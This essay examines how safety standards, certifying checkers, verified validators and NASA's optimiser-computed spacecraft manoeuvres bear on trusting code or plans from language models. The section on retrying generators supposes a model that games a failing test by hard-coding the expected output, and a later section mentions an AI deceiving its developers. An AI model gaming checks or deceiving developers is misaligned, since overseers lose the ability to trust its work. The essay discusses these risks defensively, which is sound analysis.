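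ISO 26262 leads to much the same answer as DO-178C for a code-writing model, provided that the team can justify its TD1 rating. The rating is a judgement about the whole process and is easy to set too generously. An engineer might rate error detection as high because an extensive test suite follows, without considering that the model also wrote the tests.

For tools that need qualification, ISO 26262 offers four methods: past use, evaluation of the tool's development process, validation, and development to a safety standard. It favours the last two for the most dangerous functions. For a language model, validation has the same weakness as accreditation at NASA. Both standards let teams use tools that a body such as TÜV SÜD has already certified, whereas aviation ties qualification to each project.

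Under IEC 61508, a language model that writes code remains in class T3 no matter how thoroughly engineers check the code, but a team may still be able to use it. If the team lacks evidence that a T3 tool meets its specification, the standard requires effective measures to control any failures that the tool's faults could cause in the safety system. These measures could include thorough verification of the code.

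### Why a language model is hard to qualify, and whether freezing it would help

Under DO-330, a team can reuse a qualified tool without further work only if the tool's version, operating environment and requirements stay the same. The FAA calls for an impact analysis if the tool or its environment changes. For a conventional code generator, the developers can identify which translation rules changed and repeat the relevant tests. When a supplier retrains a language model, nobody can list the requests that will now produce different code, so the team can't limit retesting in the same way.

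Variation between runs adds to the difficulty. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey on a program that checks software by mathematical analysis, discusses systems that combine this program with a language model. It argues that DO-178C, ISO 26262 and IEC 61508 assume a verification tool will return the same output for the same input. Language models may not, partly because suppliers process requests in varying batches. Slightly rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can also change the answer, and the survey describes this as the hardest variation to control.

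Some of these problems go away if the team freezes the model. The team could download a model, archive its parameters and the software that runs it, and fix the hardware and the prompt template. It could also set the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is, to zero and fix the random seed. *ESBMC* recommends pinning the version and fixing these settings, though it cautions that the infrastructure may still cause variation.

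The standards provide an argument for qualifying such a model in a narrow role. TQL-5 doesn't require the team to know how the developers built a tool, so a language model's opacity doesn't automatically rule it out. The team might limit the model to one task, such as finding variables that the code reads before giving them a value, and test it on many examples. It could also run the model alongside human reviewers and record what each missed. Pothon describes a similar route for conventional tools. A team first qualifies a checker at TQL-5, then uses its service history to argue for TQL-4 and remove checks that never found anything.

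This argument is plausible for a narrow checking task, but not for much beyond that. Freezing a model makes its errors repeatable, but not rarer or easier to find by testing. With QGen, testers can divide the inputs into classes, such as scalar or matrix signals, because the tool's requirements treat every member of a class alike. Two nearly identical prompts to a frozen model may produce different code, and no requirement specifies where such differences will occur. *ESBMC* leaves open how reproducible a combined system can become, and how that should relate to the safety level of the software. Its proposal relies on formal checks to filter the model's output, so most of the confidence would come from those checks.

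Other proposals don't depend on qualifying the model. *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (2026) uses a frozen four-billion-parameter model only to generate candidates, and leaves verification and release to an external acceptance layer. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) argues that in regulated development the approved software and its documented derivation matter, while the model's individual proposals may differ. Its method also records the model's version and inputs. Freezing the model makes those records more useful, because an investigator can rerun the same model after a fault.

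### The position in late 2026

Most of the new work in aviation concerns AI inside the aircraft. A joint working group of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE is developing a standard, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324, according to The Air Current, an aviation publication. The standard covers aeronautical products that contain AI, such as a neural network that recognises a runway. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that regulators must examine the training data and validation methods for such products as well as the software.

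The FAA's July 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance is mainly about AI in aircraft and their operation. The Air Current describes it as a 31-page "living document" with seven guiding principles. The FAA intends to work within existing safety requirements and to treat AI as a tool, with clear human responsibility. That fits the DO-178C approach to generated code, but it doesn't add a procedure for a manufacturer that wants to use a language model. The FAA's *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) covers only the agency's own employees and contractors, and its cancellation date was 23 March 2026.

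Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* on 10 September that Europe's EASA was moving towards requirements for specific domains. The systems on show in Cologne included AI for certification work as well as for the cockpit, so the distinction between AI in the aircraft and AI that helps to approve it will matter to EASA too. Neither agency appears to have issued separate rules for language models that write airborne code, so the ordinary tool criteria apply until one does.

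ISO and IEC address both uses in a 2024 technical report, TR 5469. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect against AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design and develop safety functions. A technical report sets no requirements. The intended successor, TS 22440, is a technical specification and so can set them, which would give industrial engineers more guidance than the tool classes of IEC 61508.

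US Department of Defense (DoD) guidance addresses generated code directly and is stricter than the civil aviation rules. According to DoD's *Leading Practices for Code Completion and Generation*, generative AI should not produce executable logic for safety-critical or mission-critical software, including software tied to weapons. It may help review human-written code, and outside these high-risk areas it may draft simple tests for people to complete. The page is marked as a draft not yet for dissemination, so it is weak evidence of settled policy.

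DO-178C and the defence draft seem to set almost opposite rules. Under DO-178C, a civil manufacturer may have an unqualified model write Level A code if it verifies the code fully, but must qualify a model that replaces a reviewer. The defence draft forbids the model to write such code but allows it to review. The two agree more closely if the model reviews code in addition to a human, because DO-178C then requires no qualification. The defence draft's ban on writing code is harder to justify if verification is complete. It makes more sense as a precaution against reviewers trusting code because it looks right, a risk the draft describes.

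The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) treats AI components and AI programming tools separately, but doesn't recommend how the Defense Department should use either. The committee thought the technology was changing too quickly for specific advice to be reliable. It expected its general recommendations to remain valid. One of them, which applies directly to generated code, is to use machine-verified evidence instead of manually checked documents wherever possible.

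## What a check can prove without trusting the generator

An answer can be much easier to check than to find. Suppose a program reports that 21 is the largest whole number that divides both 252 and 105. Division confirms that 21 divides both, but not that it is the largest number that does. The program can prove that too by also returning −2 and 5, because 252 × (−2) + 105 × 5 = 21. Any number that divides 252 and 105 also divides the left side of this equation, so it divides 21 and can't be larger than 21. An engineer can check this argument without knowing how the program found the numbers.

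### Answers that come with a proof

The two extra numbers form a certificate. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) defines a certifying algorithm as one that supplies, with each output, an easily checked proof that no bug has affected it. A separate checker takes the input, output and certificate, and accepts only if the certificate proves the output correct. If the checker rejects the output, the output may still be correct and only the certificate wrong, but the user discards both.

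The idea gained support through a bug in LEDA, a library of programs for networks and geometry. In 1991 its developers added a test of whether a network can be drawn on paper without lines crossing. Two years later a researcher sent them a network that had failed the test, along with a drawing of it without crossings. The published algorithm was correct, but the programmer had implemented it incorrectly, and Mehlhorn and his colleague Näher took some days to find the mistake.

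They then had the program justify both of its answers. If it answers that a network can be drawn without crossings, it lists the order of the lines around each point. The checker uses this list to count the regions of the drawing and, for a connected network, confirms that points plus regions equal lines plus two. If the program answers that the network can't be drawn without crossings, it identifies a part of the network that has one of two forms known to be impossible to draw that way. The user has to understand why such a part proves the answer, but not the much harder theorem that every network that can't be drawn without crossings contains one.

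An optimiser's output can be even simpler to check. Mathematica 4.2 returned 2 when asked for the smallest x that satisfied both x = 1 and x = 2. Substituting 2 into the first condition reveals the error. The checker can also be simple enough for its developers to prove its code correct, whereas the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *How to Trust the Output of Your Program* describes such proofs as impractical for most real-world programs.

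Checking is harder when the claim is that something doesn't exist. A list of burns that reaches the right orbit within every limit proves that a safe list exists. To confirm that no other safe list uses less fuel, a checker has to show that every list using less fuel misses the orbit or breaks a limit. *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* (2020) reports that a leading planner sometimes wrongly reported that no plan of a certain length existed. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (2025) uses certificates and a verified checker to address the corresponding problem for plans with timed actions. For a spacecraft, safety is easier to check than fuel efficiency and usually matters more, because an unsafe plan can end the mission.

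McConnell and colleagues know of more than 100 certifying algorithms. They also proved that any deterministic program can supply weak certificates with little loss of speed, but their construction needs a formal proof that the program is correct. Nobody has such a proof for a language model, so engineers need certificates that suit each task.

### Checking each compilation

A proof that a compiler is correct has to cover every program the compiler might receive. In 1998, Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed checking each compilation instead, a method they called translation validation.

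The validator pairs up points in the source program and the compiled one, such as the start of the same loop, and matches each source variable with the place where the compiled program keeps its value. For each stretch of code between paired points, it then writes a logical condition: if the matched values agree at the start, they must agree at the end. A theorem prover, a program that searches for logical proofs, tries to prove every condition. For example, if the source multiplies a number by four and the compiled code shifts its binary digits two places to the left, the prover must show that the results agree for every possible value of the number.

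When all the proofs succeed, the compiled program does what the source does, even if the compiler has bugs elsewhere. A proof may fail because the compiler made an error, or because the validator could not verify a legitimate optimisation.

Translation validation requires a source with an exact meaning. An engineer could use it to check a language model's conversion of an old Fortran routine into C, or its faster version of an existing function, but not code that the model wrote from an English request.

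### Code that carries its own proof

George Necula and Peter Lee developed proof-carrying code in the mid-1990s so that a computer could safely run programs from strangers. The receiver publishes a safety policy, for example that a program may read and write only its own memory. The producer sends the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. From the program, the receiver's own tool derives a formula that must be true if the program is safe. The computer runs the program only after a small checker confirms that the proof establishes this formula.

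The producer does the hard work of finding the proof, and the receiver only has to check each step. If someone alters the program in transit, the formula normally changes and the old proof no longer proves it. If the proof still holds, the altered program also obeys the policy.

Necula and Lee tried proof-carrying code on packet filters, small programs that select network messages inside an operating system. A filter with a valid proof could still select the wrong messages, because the policy it was proved to meet covered only safety. A project that received flight code from a language model would face the same limit. The project could let the model write the proof too, since a bad proof would fail the check, but it would have to write the policy itself.

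### Replaying a plan against a model

A plan needs no separate certificate, because a validator can replay it step by step. Most planning competitions use a validator called VAL. It reads the planning problem in PDDL, a standard language for describing actions, starting conditions and goals. According to *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* (2025), VAL checks whether each action's preconditions hold when it is due to run, then whether the final state matches the goal, and returns an error if either check fails.

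Suppose a spacecraft has to take a picture and send it to Earth. Its battery starts with 70 watt-hours and must never fall below 30. A planner proposes four actions:

| Action | Precondition | Energy (Wh) | Charge afterwards (Wh) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm the camera | Camera is switched on | −10 | 60 | Passes |
| Take the picture | Camera is warm | −15 | 45 | Passes |
| Send the picture | Picture is in memory | −25 | 20 | Breaks the battery limit |
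| Recharge | Panels face the Sun | +40 | 60 | Comes too late |

The final state looks fine, with the picture on Earth and 60 watt-hours in the battery. The validator has to replay the whole plan to find that the third action breaks the limit. If the planner moves the recharge before the transmission, the charge goes from 70 to 60, 45, 85 and 60 watt-hours, and the plan passes. The actions can be ordered in 24 ways, but the validator only has to check the order the planner chose. With 20 actions there are more than two billion billion orders, but the validator still replays only 20 steps.

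Timed actions complicate this because they can overlap. *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning* (Abdulaziz and Koller, 2022) gives the example of a lift whose door must stay closed while the lift is moving. The paper's validator lists every moment at which an action starts or ends. At each one, it checks the preconditions of the actions that are starting or ending, and the conditions that other actions need throughout. It also rejects simultaneous actions that interfere, for instance when one changes a fact that the other relies on. On the spacecraft, transmission might require the antenna to face Earth throughout, so a recharge that turned the spacecraft away would have to wait.

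Such rules make the validator complicated, which weakens the main reason for trusting it over the planner. Abdulaziz and Koller make this criticism of VAL, which is written in C++, a language that is hard to reason about formally. They also note that parts of PDDL are ambiguous, so two validators can give different results for the same plan. Validators have also had bugs. The download page *VAL is 'The Automatic Validation Tool For PDDL, including PDDL3 and PDDL+'* lists "some significant bug fixes" in one version. In *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018) report finding bugs in existing validators.

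Their remedy was to prove a validator correct in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant in which a small core program checks every step of a proof. They defined exactly what a valid plan is, then proved that their validator implements the definition. The 2018 validator handles plans without durations, and Abdulaziz and Koller extended the method to timed actions. The definition leaves out programming detail so that people can judge it by reading it, because the proof can't show that the definition is right. The proof also can't show that a transmission really uses 25 watt-hours.

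### AutoCert and the Constellation navigation code

Ewen Denney of NASA's Ames Research Center and Bernd Fischer of the University of Southampton applied per-program checking to flight code. Constellation, NASA's former programme to return astronauts to the Moon, turned Simulink diagrams into guidance and navigation software with Real-Time Workshop, a MathWorks tool that nobody had qualified for this use.

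AutoCert verified each generated program and treated the generator as a black box. Denney and Fischer describe it most fully in *A Verification-Driven Approach to Traceability and Documentation for Auto-Generated Mathematical Software*. Their main example was a module that calculated a spacecraft's attitude and related quantities, such as its speed as a Mach number.

Software of this kind constantly converts between coordinate frames. One frame has axes that point north, east and down from the vehicle, another turns with the Earth, and a third doesn't turn with it. In C, a velocity is three numbers whichever frame it is in, so a compiler will accept a program that mixes up the frames. The engineers had recorded the frames only in comments and names, and the names could mislead. In one generated file, the calculation of the Mach number was scattered between lines 247 and 624, and the generator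 had reused a variable called "sin_theta" to hold the vehicle's speed.

An engineer first gave AutoCert assumptions about the module's inputs and requirements for its outputs. For example, she might state that one input was a true heading and require an output to represent the rotation from one named frame to another.

AutoCert then inferred annotations, which describe what the variables contain at particular points in the program. This type of verification depends on annotations, and programmers often have to write them by hand. AutoCert could infer them because a code generator writes the same operation in much the same way each time, and Denney and Fischer supplied patterns for these recurring forms. The tool started from a variable in a requirement, searched backwards for the statements that set it, and annotated the code along the way. It then did the same for the variables those statements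 used, until it reached the assumptions.

One pattern described a rotation from the north-east-down frame to the navigation frame, which the code implemented as nine assignments that filled a three-by-three matrix. Each entry had a required value. For example, the first had to equal the cosine of the heading minus the platform's azimuth, and the last had to be one. A rotation to the Earth-fixed frame had the same form, so AutoCert traced the likely value of each entry to tell the two rotations apart.

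AutoCert then turned the annotated program into logical formulas called verification conditions. Automated theorem provers tried to prove these from about 30 axioms each on coordinate frames, linear algebra and arithmetic. Under one axiom, if a first rotation matrix converts from frame A to frame B and a second converts from B to C, their product converts from A to C. If the program combined rotations whose frames didn't match, this axiom couldn't justify the result.

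The patterns didn't have to be trustworthy. A wrong pattern produced an annotation that the provers couldn't confirm, so it usually caused a false alarm rather than a false acceptance. Besides coordinate frames, AutoCert could check the order of rotation angles and general safety properties, such as whether a program initialized each variable before using it and stayed within array bounds.

In one trial, the generator produced 201 lines of code with its optimisations switched off. AutoCert checked five frame requirements, which produced 80 verification conditions, and the provers proved them all. For 792 lines of optimised code from an earlier version of the module, two requirements produced 64 conditions, and the provers again proved them all. The method worked on real navigation code, but these trials don't measure how many faults it would catch, because Denney and Fischer didn't plant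 any.

AutoCert also generated a report for human reviewers, explaining how each requirement followed from the assumptions. The report included warnings, for example that no proof had used the assumptions about the launch pad's latitude and longitude. Denney and Fischer tried the report on one reviewer, who had experience of code reviews but was not a navigation expert. The reviewer first tried to trace part of the optimised code to the diagram without the report, and gave up after four hours. A similar task was easier with the report, though the reviewer still thought the links from code to concepts were inadequate. One person's experience is weak evidence, but the first attempt illustrates how hard generated code can be to review by hand.

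The theorem provers were a weak point, because they are large programs and some had produced false proofs in competitions. Denney and Fischer's earlier paper on two other code generators, *Extending Source Code Generators for Evidence-based Software Certification*, used a second, older prover to check the steps of each proof. The prover EP solved 48 of 109 difficult problems, and the check fully confirmed 46 of its proofs. The older prover couldn't complete certain steps in the other two, so they may still be correct. SPASS, another prover, solved 83 of the problems, and all its proofs passed a less complete check.

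*Generating Code Review Documentation for Auto-Generated Mission-Critical Software* states that if AutoCert finds no bugs, the source code is guaranteed to meet the stated requirements. In *Building Heterogeneous Safety Cases for Automatically Generated Code*, Basir, Denney and Fischer set out the conditions on that guarantee. AutoCert examined the source code, not the compiled program. It didn't prove that the program would finish, or finish in time, and it treated the computer's rounded arithmetic as exact. Contradictory assumptions would have made the proofs worthless, because anything can be proved from a contradiction. People also had to confirm that each formula expressed the written requirement, and that each name in the diagram referred to the right variable in the code.

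AutoCert would probably work less well on code from a language model, because that code doesn't follow fixed forms that AutoCert's patterns could describe. Its division of labour would still be useful, since the language model could propose the annotations along with the code and the provers would reject any that were false. Someone other than the model would have to set the requirements.

### How many bad candidates get through

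Most checkers are less exact than a proof, and miss some faults. How much that matters depends on the generator. Let p be the share of candidates that are bad, m the share of bad candidates that the checker wrongly accepts (its miss rate), and f the share of good candidates that it wrongly rejects (its false-alarm rate). Of all candidates, a share pm are bad and accepted, while (1 − p)(1 − f) are good and accepted. The share of accepted candidates that are bad is therefore:

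**pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f))**

Suppose a checker accepts every good candidate and misses 5 per cent of bad ones. If a good generator produces 1,000 candidates, 100 of them bad, the checker accepts five bad candidates and 900 good ones, so about 0.6 per cent of what it accepts is bad. If a poor generator produces 1,000 candidates, 900 of them bad, the checker accepts 45 bad candidates and 100 good ones, so about 31 per cent of what it accepts is bad. To bring that below 1 per cent, the checker would have to miss no more than about one of the 900 bad candidates.

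An engineer can ignore how a candidate was produced only if the checker misses nothing that matters. Otherwise she needs some idea of how often the generator is wrong. False alarms matter too, because they remove good candidates and so raise the share of bad ones among those accepted. If the checker also rejected half of the poor generator's good candidates, that share would rise to 47 per cent. The miss rate can also differ between generators, since one may make mistakes that are harder to spot.

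### Letting the generator try again

After a rejection, an engineer can ask the generator for another candidate. With the poor generator, a single attempt has a 4.5 per cent chance of producing a bad candidate that the checker accepts. Usually the checker rejects the candidate and the task remains unsolved. If she keeps asking until the checker accepts something, every task eventually gets an answer, and 31 per cent of those answers are bad. The formula gives the same share of bad candidates among those accepted as before, but far more tasks now end with a bad plan or program.

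The risk of accepting a bad candidate is higher when the task is impossible, because every candidate is bad. If the checker has an independent 5 per cent chance of missing each one, it has a 64 per cent chance of accepting at least one in 20 attempts. A planner should be able to report that it can't find a safe sequence, and the engineer should limit the number of attempts and record them all.

Feedback changes the candidates. If a validator reports that the third action breaks the battery limit, the generator can move the recharge, which fixes a real fault and lowers p, the share of candidates that are bad. But if a test reports that a program returned 7 instead of 9, a language model might add a line that returns 9 for that one input, which raises m, the share of bad candidates that the check misses. Suppose feedback lowers p from 90 to 50 per cent but raises m from 5 to 50 per cent. The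 bad share of accepted candidates then rises from 31 to 33 per cent, even though the generator produces five times as many good candidates. An engineer can guard against this by hiding some tests from the generator and running them only once, at the end. This works only if she doesn't send those results back to the generator, because they would then become part of the feedback.

A proof checker that works correctly will reject every candidate that violates the specification, however many attempts the generator makes. But more attempts can still produce a candidate that satisfies the specification in a way nobody wanted.

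### When the specification or the model is wrong

The battery plan illustrates three mistakes that even a perfect validator would miss. First, the engineer could write the wrong specification. If she requires at least 30 watt-hours at the end of the plan instead of throughout, the validator correctly accepts the original order, even though the battery still falls to 20 watt-hours.

The model of the world could also be wrong. Suppose the transmitter needs 60 watt-hours in the cold, not the 25 in the model. The corrected plan then takes the battery from 85 watt-hours down to 25, but the validator calculates that 60 will remain and accepts the plan. To find the error, engineers would have to compare the model with measurements from the spacecraft or from tests of its transmitter.

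The hardest mistake to find is leaving out a requirement. Turning the panels towards the Sun might also point the camera at it and ruin the sensor. If the model doesn't include the camera's direction, a check against that model can't detect the problem. AutoCert's reports could help reviewers check the stated requirements, because they translate the formal versions back into ordinary English, but they could not list requirements that the engineers had forgotten. Finding those takes people who know the spacecraft and its hazards.

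If a language model writes the specification as well as the code, both may contain the same misreading, as with generated tests, so someone has to compare the specification with what the mission needs. This is worthwhile if the specification is much shorter than the code, as it is for a battery limit. But for some software, a complete specification is nearly as long and intricate as the program.

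### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes applying this approach to AI systems in general, using three components. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may put an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. In the battery example, the three components correspond to the energy figures, the 30 watt-hour limit and the validator.

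The proposal appeals to people who doubt that testing can make a powerful AI system safe. A proof covers every situation in the model, including those nobody thought to test. The guarantee would hold even if the AI was trying to deceive its developers, as long as the verifier was sound and the model and specification were right.

Critics focus on the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs give strong guarantees about systems of symbols, not about the physical world. For instance, proving that a new molecule won't harm anyone would require an accurate model of the human body and data that nobody can collect. Defenders can reply that a model may be cautious instead of exact, for example by assuming the highest plausible energy use for every transmission. This works well for batteries and orbits, where engineers know the plausible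 range, but it helps little with an AI system that talks to millions of people, because nobody knows how to set bounds on what those people might do with its advice.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency backed related work with £59 million through its Safeguarded AI programme, directed by Dalrymple. The programme aimed to build a "gatekeeper" that would check the actions of other AI systems, with proposed uses in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. Engineers in these fields can at least describe most of the system and its limits. No developer appears to have produced such a guarantee for a general-purpose language model.

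## Flight records of optimiser-computed manoeuvres

Engineers can model a spacecraft's rotation well, and since 2006 they have turned the International Space Station, the TRACE solar telescope and the Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter along paths computed by general-purpose optimal-control software. This software uses numerical optimisation to work out how to steer a system over time. Engineers ran it on the ground and sent the results to the spacecraft as commands. They relied on checking each path rather than on qualifying the optimiser.

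### Turning the space station without thrusters

The space station controls its orientation with thrusters and four control moment gyroscopes, which are heavy spinning wheels in tilting frames. Tilting a wheel turns the station and uses electricity instead of propellant. Each gyroscope can store 4,881 newton-metre-seconds of angular momentum and exert a torque of up to 68 newton-metres. If the gyroscopes together reach their momentum limit, which engineers call saturation, they can no longer control the station. Bedrossian, Bhatt and colleagues (2009) explain in *Zero-propellant maneuver guidance* that large turns could saturate the gyroscopes even at low speed, so until 2006 all such turns used thrusters. Firing the thrusters uses propellant, contaminates the solar arrays and stresses the station's structure.

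The gyroscopes saturate because they counteract outside forces. Gravity pulls slightly harder on the parts of the station nearest the Earth, and the thin upper atmosphere drags on the station. The flight software normally turns the station about one fixed axis, which is the shortest rotation between two orientations but does not account for these forces. In a simulated two-hour turn of 90 degrees about a fixed axis, the gyroscopes saturated after about 2,600 seconds.

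Nazareth Bedrossian of the Draper Laboratory, an engineering research company, proposed a longer path on which the outside forces would help turn the station. He called it the Zero Propellant Maneuver. According to Rice University's *Student calculates a cost-saving maneuver for space station* (2006), Sagar Bhatt, a student, calculated the path for the first flight while a fellow at Draper.

Bedrossian and Bhatt set out one version of the optimiser's problem in a 2008 conference paper:

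**minimise ∫ |u(t)|² dt, subject to |H(t)| ≤ H_max and |dH/dt| ≤ T_max**

Here u is the control torque, H is the total momentum in the gyroscopes, and H_max and T_max are their momentum and torque limits. The path also had to obey the equations for the station's rotation, including gravity and drag, and to begin and end with specified orientations, rotation rates and momentum. The final momentum mattered because the station's normal controller had to take over from there. The optimiser, a commercial program called DIDO, described the path with polynomials defined by their values at a limited number of moments, which reduced a search over all possible paths to a search for a finite list of numbers.

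For the 90-degree turn, Bedrossian and Bhatt gave the optimiser different starting guesses and got three different solutions. One stayed close to the shortest rotation, one rolled the station far to the side, and one turned it 270 degrees the opposite way. The third needed the least gyroscope capacity at its peak. The first left the least spare capacity, but NASA flew a path similar to it because that path was close enough to the usual rotation to need no additional thermal analysis. The optimisation problem didn't include temperature, so people had to take it into account.

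The station's computer could hold only 200 commands, so the engineers turned each path into 80 pairs of commands. Each pair set a rotation rate and then, at least one second later, an orientation. The existing software moved the station from one orientation to the next. Every command had a fixed clock time, so the list was valid for only one start time.

### How the station flights compared with prediction

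An editorial in IEEE Control Systems Magazine (2009) pointed out that the station could tumble out of control if a turn goes wrong. *Zero Propellant Maneuver Flight Results for 180° ISS Rotation*, by Bedrossian, Bhatt and colleagues, gives the fullest account of the checks. Work on a turn usually began about 30 days before the flight. Engineers tested a first path in simulation, then studied how far conditions could depart from the assumptions before the turn would need thrusters. At 21 days, they sent the path to the flight controllers to check radio coverage, and to the thermal and power specialists. They repeated the verification at seven days with updated orbit and atmosphere data, and delivered the final path three days before the flight.

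The main check was the Space Station Multi-Rigid Body Simulation, which modelled the station in more detail than the optimiser did. For the 180-degree turn, the optimiser predicted that the gyroscopes would reach 62 per cent of their capacity, and the simulation predicted 70 per cent. The station made the turn on 3 March 2007 in two hours and 47 minutes, using three gyroscopes and no propellant. The gyroscopes peaked at 76 per cent of capacity. An identical turn with thrusters two months earlier had used about 50 kilograms of propellant, at an estimated cost of about $1 million.

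The simulation accounted for more than half of the optimiser's error but was still too optimistic. Bedrossian and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to the simulation's fidelity, uncertainty about the station's mass properties, and the movement of its rotating joints. The joints that turn the station's heat radiators behaved very differently from the pre-flight assumptions.

The turn had a wide enough margin to absorb the error. In random simulation trials, the path tolerated initial errors of at least two degrees in orientation, 0.005 degrees per second in rotation rate, and, in momentum, more than a quarter of the combined capacity of three gyroscopes. However, the engineers varied only one quantity at a time, so the trials don't show the effect of several moderate errors together.

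The published conditions for intervening concern the start and end of the turn. If the station was outside the tolerated range before the turn, the team could redesign the path or use thrusters to correct the station's state. Thrusters could also correct the final state before the normal controller took over. Bedrossian and colleagues give no momentum level at which controllers would have aborted the turn partway through. During the turn, the software was set not to fire the thrusters automatically to relieve the gyroscopes.

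An abort limit that depended on people on the ground would have been unreliable in any case. During the 90-degree turn on 5 November 2006, ground controllers lost the station's telemetry twice, at the beginning and the end, when the momentum was changing fastest. That turn also succeeded, and momentum peaked below 70 per cent in the telemetry received. According to GPS Daily's *Draper Developed Trajectory Maneuvers ISS Without Using Propellant*, it too used only three gyroscopes.

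NASA trusted the Zero Propellant Maneuver enough to include it in a backup plan for the loss of automatic thruster control. Bedrossian, Bhatt and Alaniz report that the planning team chose a procedure in which the crew or ground would first slow the station with manual thruster firings and then use the maneuver to reach the station's long-term orientation. *Transitioning ISS dynamic events from propulsive to non-propulsive control* describes a later version that combines gyroscopes with some thruster firings. This version was part of a wider move away from thrusters that saved more than 300 kilograms of propellant a year.

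### TRACE's shortest-time slews

The Transition Region and Coronal Explorer (TRACE) was a NASA telescope that photographed the Sun. Its designers expected it to make slews, or changes in pointing direction, of less than one degree. In August 2010, at the end of its mission, engineers used it to test large slews that took as little time as possible. TRACE was a sensible place to try a new kind of manoeuvre because losing an old telescope would have been much less serious than losing an inhabited space station.

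Karpenko, Bhatt and colleagues explain in *Flight Results for a Revolutionary Approach to Maximizing Spacecraft Imaging Capability* how a longer slew can take less time. TRACE measured its rotation with gyros, whose software limit was 0.5 degrees per second about each of three axes, and turning faster than the gyros could measure would have caused a loss of control. A slew mainly about one axis could therefore go little faster than 0.5 degrees per second, but one that used all three axes equally could reach √3 × 0.5, or about 0.87 degrees per second. The optimiser searched for paths that used this extra speed. Its model also included the four reaction wheels that turned the telescope, their limits on speed, torque and power, and the filters that kept the wheels from shaking the structure.

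In one test, the TRACE telescope turned through 80 degrees in the ordinary way and then made the same turn along an optimised path. The second path was about 20 degrees longer but took 36 seconds less, a saving of 21 per cent. The peak rate was 0.86 degrees per second, almost exactly the maximum. In another test, TRACE moved between the points of a star-shaped pattern, as an imaging satellite might move between targets. The time savings on individual moves ranged from 2 to 24 per cent and averaged about 10 per cent over the whole sequence.

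Four checks came before the flights. The team tested each path for optimality, then ran its control commands through the equations of motion to see whether the path was feasible between the moments the optimiser had examined. The Naval Postgraduate School, where two of the four researchers worked, tested the slews on its own detailed simulation of TRACE. Flight software specialists at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center "independently" ran similar tests. Karpenko and colleagues call all four checks mandatory because nobody had flown such slews before.

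The Goddard tests are the clearest case of organisational separation in these flight records, but it is less certain how much technical separation they provided. Karpenko and colleagues don't explain whether Goddard used its own model of the telescope, and they thank NASA staff for explaining how TRACE and its control system worked. If that explanation contained a mistake, both sets of tests could have repeated it. The team built a factor of safety into the gyro limits, but published no abort conditions or range of tolerated errors in the telescope's mass properties.

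### What an optimality test can show

The optimality test on TRACE's paths extends a rule from school calculus. The slope is zero at the bottom of a smooth curve, so a point with a steep slope can't be the minimum. Pontryagin's principle, from the 1950s, sets similar conditions for a whole path. It pairs each quantity in the model, such as a rotation rate or a wheel speed, with a second that measures how much a small change in the first would affect the final result. If the path is optimal, these paired quantities must satisfy certain equations throughout. TRACE's model had 19 quantities, so the full set had 38 differential equations. DIDO's method estimates the paired quantities along with the path, so the software can run the test automatically.

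A failed test suggests that the optimiser stopped too early or made a numerical error, but a pass doesn't prove that the path is optimal. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient, just as the slope is zero at the bottom of a shallow dip as well as at the bottom of a deeper valley beside it. Several paths can pass, so NASA couldn't have used the test to choose which of the three station paths to fly.

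For safety, the optimality test's greater weakness is that it relies on the model of the spacecraft being correct, so it can pass a dangerous path if the model is wrong. A feasibility check that uses the same equations has the same weakness. The optimality test can also reject a slow, cautious path that is safe.

Optimal paths also tend to reach their limits, because using any spare speed or torque could usually improve the result. TRACE reached 0.86 degrees per second against a limit of 0.87. An error in a limit is therefore more dangerous on an optimal path than on an ordinary one that never comes near it. The safest remedy is to build the margin into the limit before running the optimiser, as the TRACE team did.

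### The lunar orbiter's fast manoeuvres

The Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has circled the Moon since 2009. It normally points its instruments straight down but often turns to observe other targets. In 2018 its controllers switched off the ageing unit that measured its rotation, so it had to estimate its rotation with the help of two star-tracking cameras. If the Sun, Earth or Moon blocked both cameras during a large turn, the orbiter would lose that information. The engineers therefore needed turns that were fast and avoided bright objects.

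*Fast Attitude Maneuvers for the Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter*, by Karpenko, Lippman and colleagues, describes an optimiser called FastMan. It minimised the time of a slew while limiting the rotation rate to 0.13 degrees per second about each axis. It also kept each star tracker at least 25 degrees from the Sun and 15 degrees from the Earth and Moon, and the main instruments at least 63 degrees from the Sun. Elsewhere, Karpenko and colleagues give the requirement for the instruments as 60 degrees. They don't explain the difference, which may be a margin.

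The checks used mission tools from Goddard, and each could catch a different mistake. One tool tested a planned path for blocked star trackers and exposure to the Sun, another displayed where the instrument would point, and a third examined temperature and power. A high-fidelity simulation modelled the spacecraft and its control system. A test bench with the orbiter's type of flight computer could confirm that the computer would accept the ground software's commands. Karpenko and colleagues don't say whether people outside the FastMan team ran the checks, and they don't set out abort conditions.

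The worked example for FastMan was an observation in November 2017, for which a fast slew was planned alongside the standard one. The fast slew took about 38 per cent less time and stayed within the rate limits in simulation, which is good evidence that FastMan could save time. But the bright objects were never close enough to affect the slew's path, so the example is weak evidence that FastMan could steer safely around the Sun.

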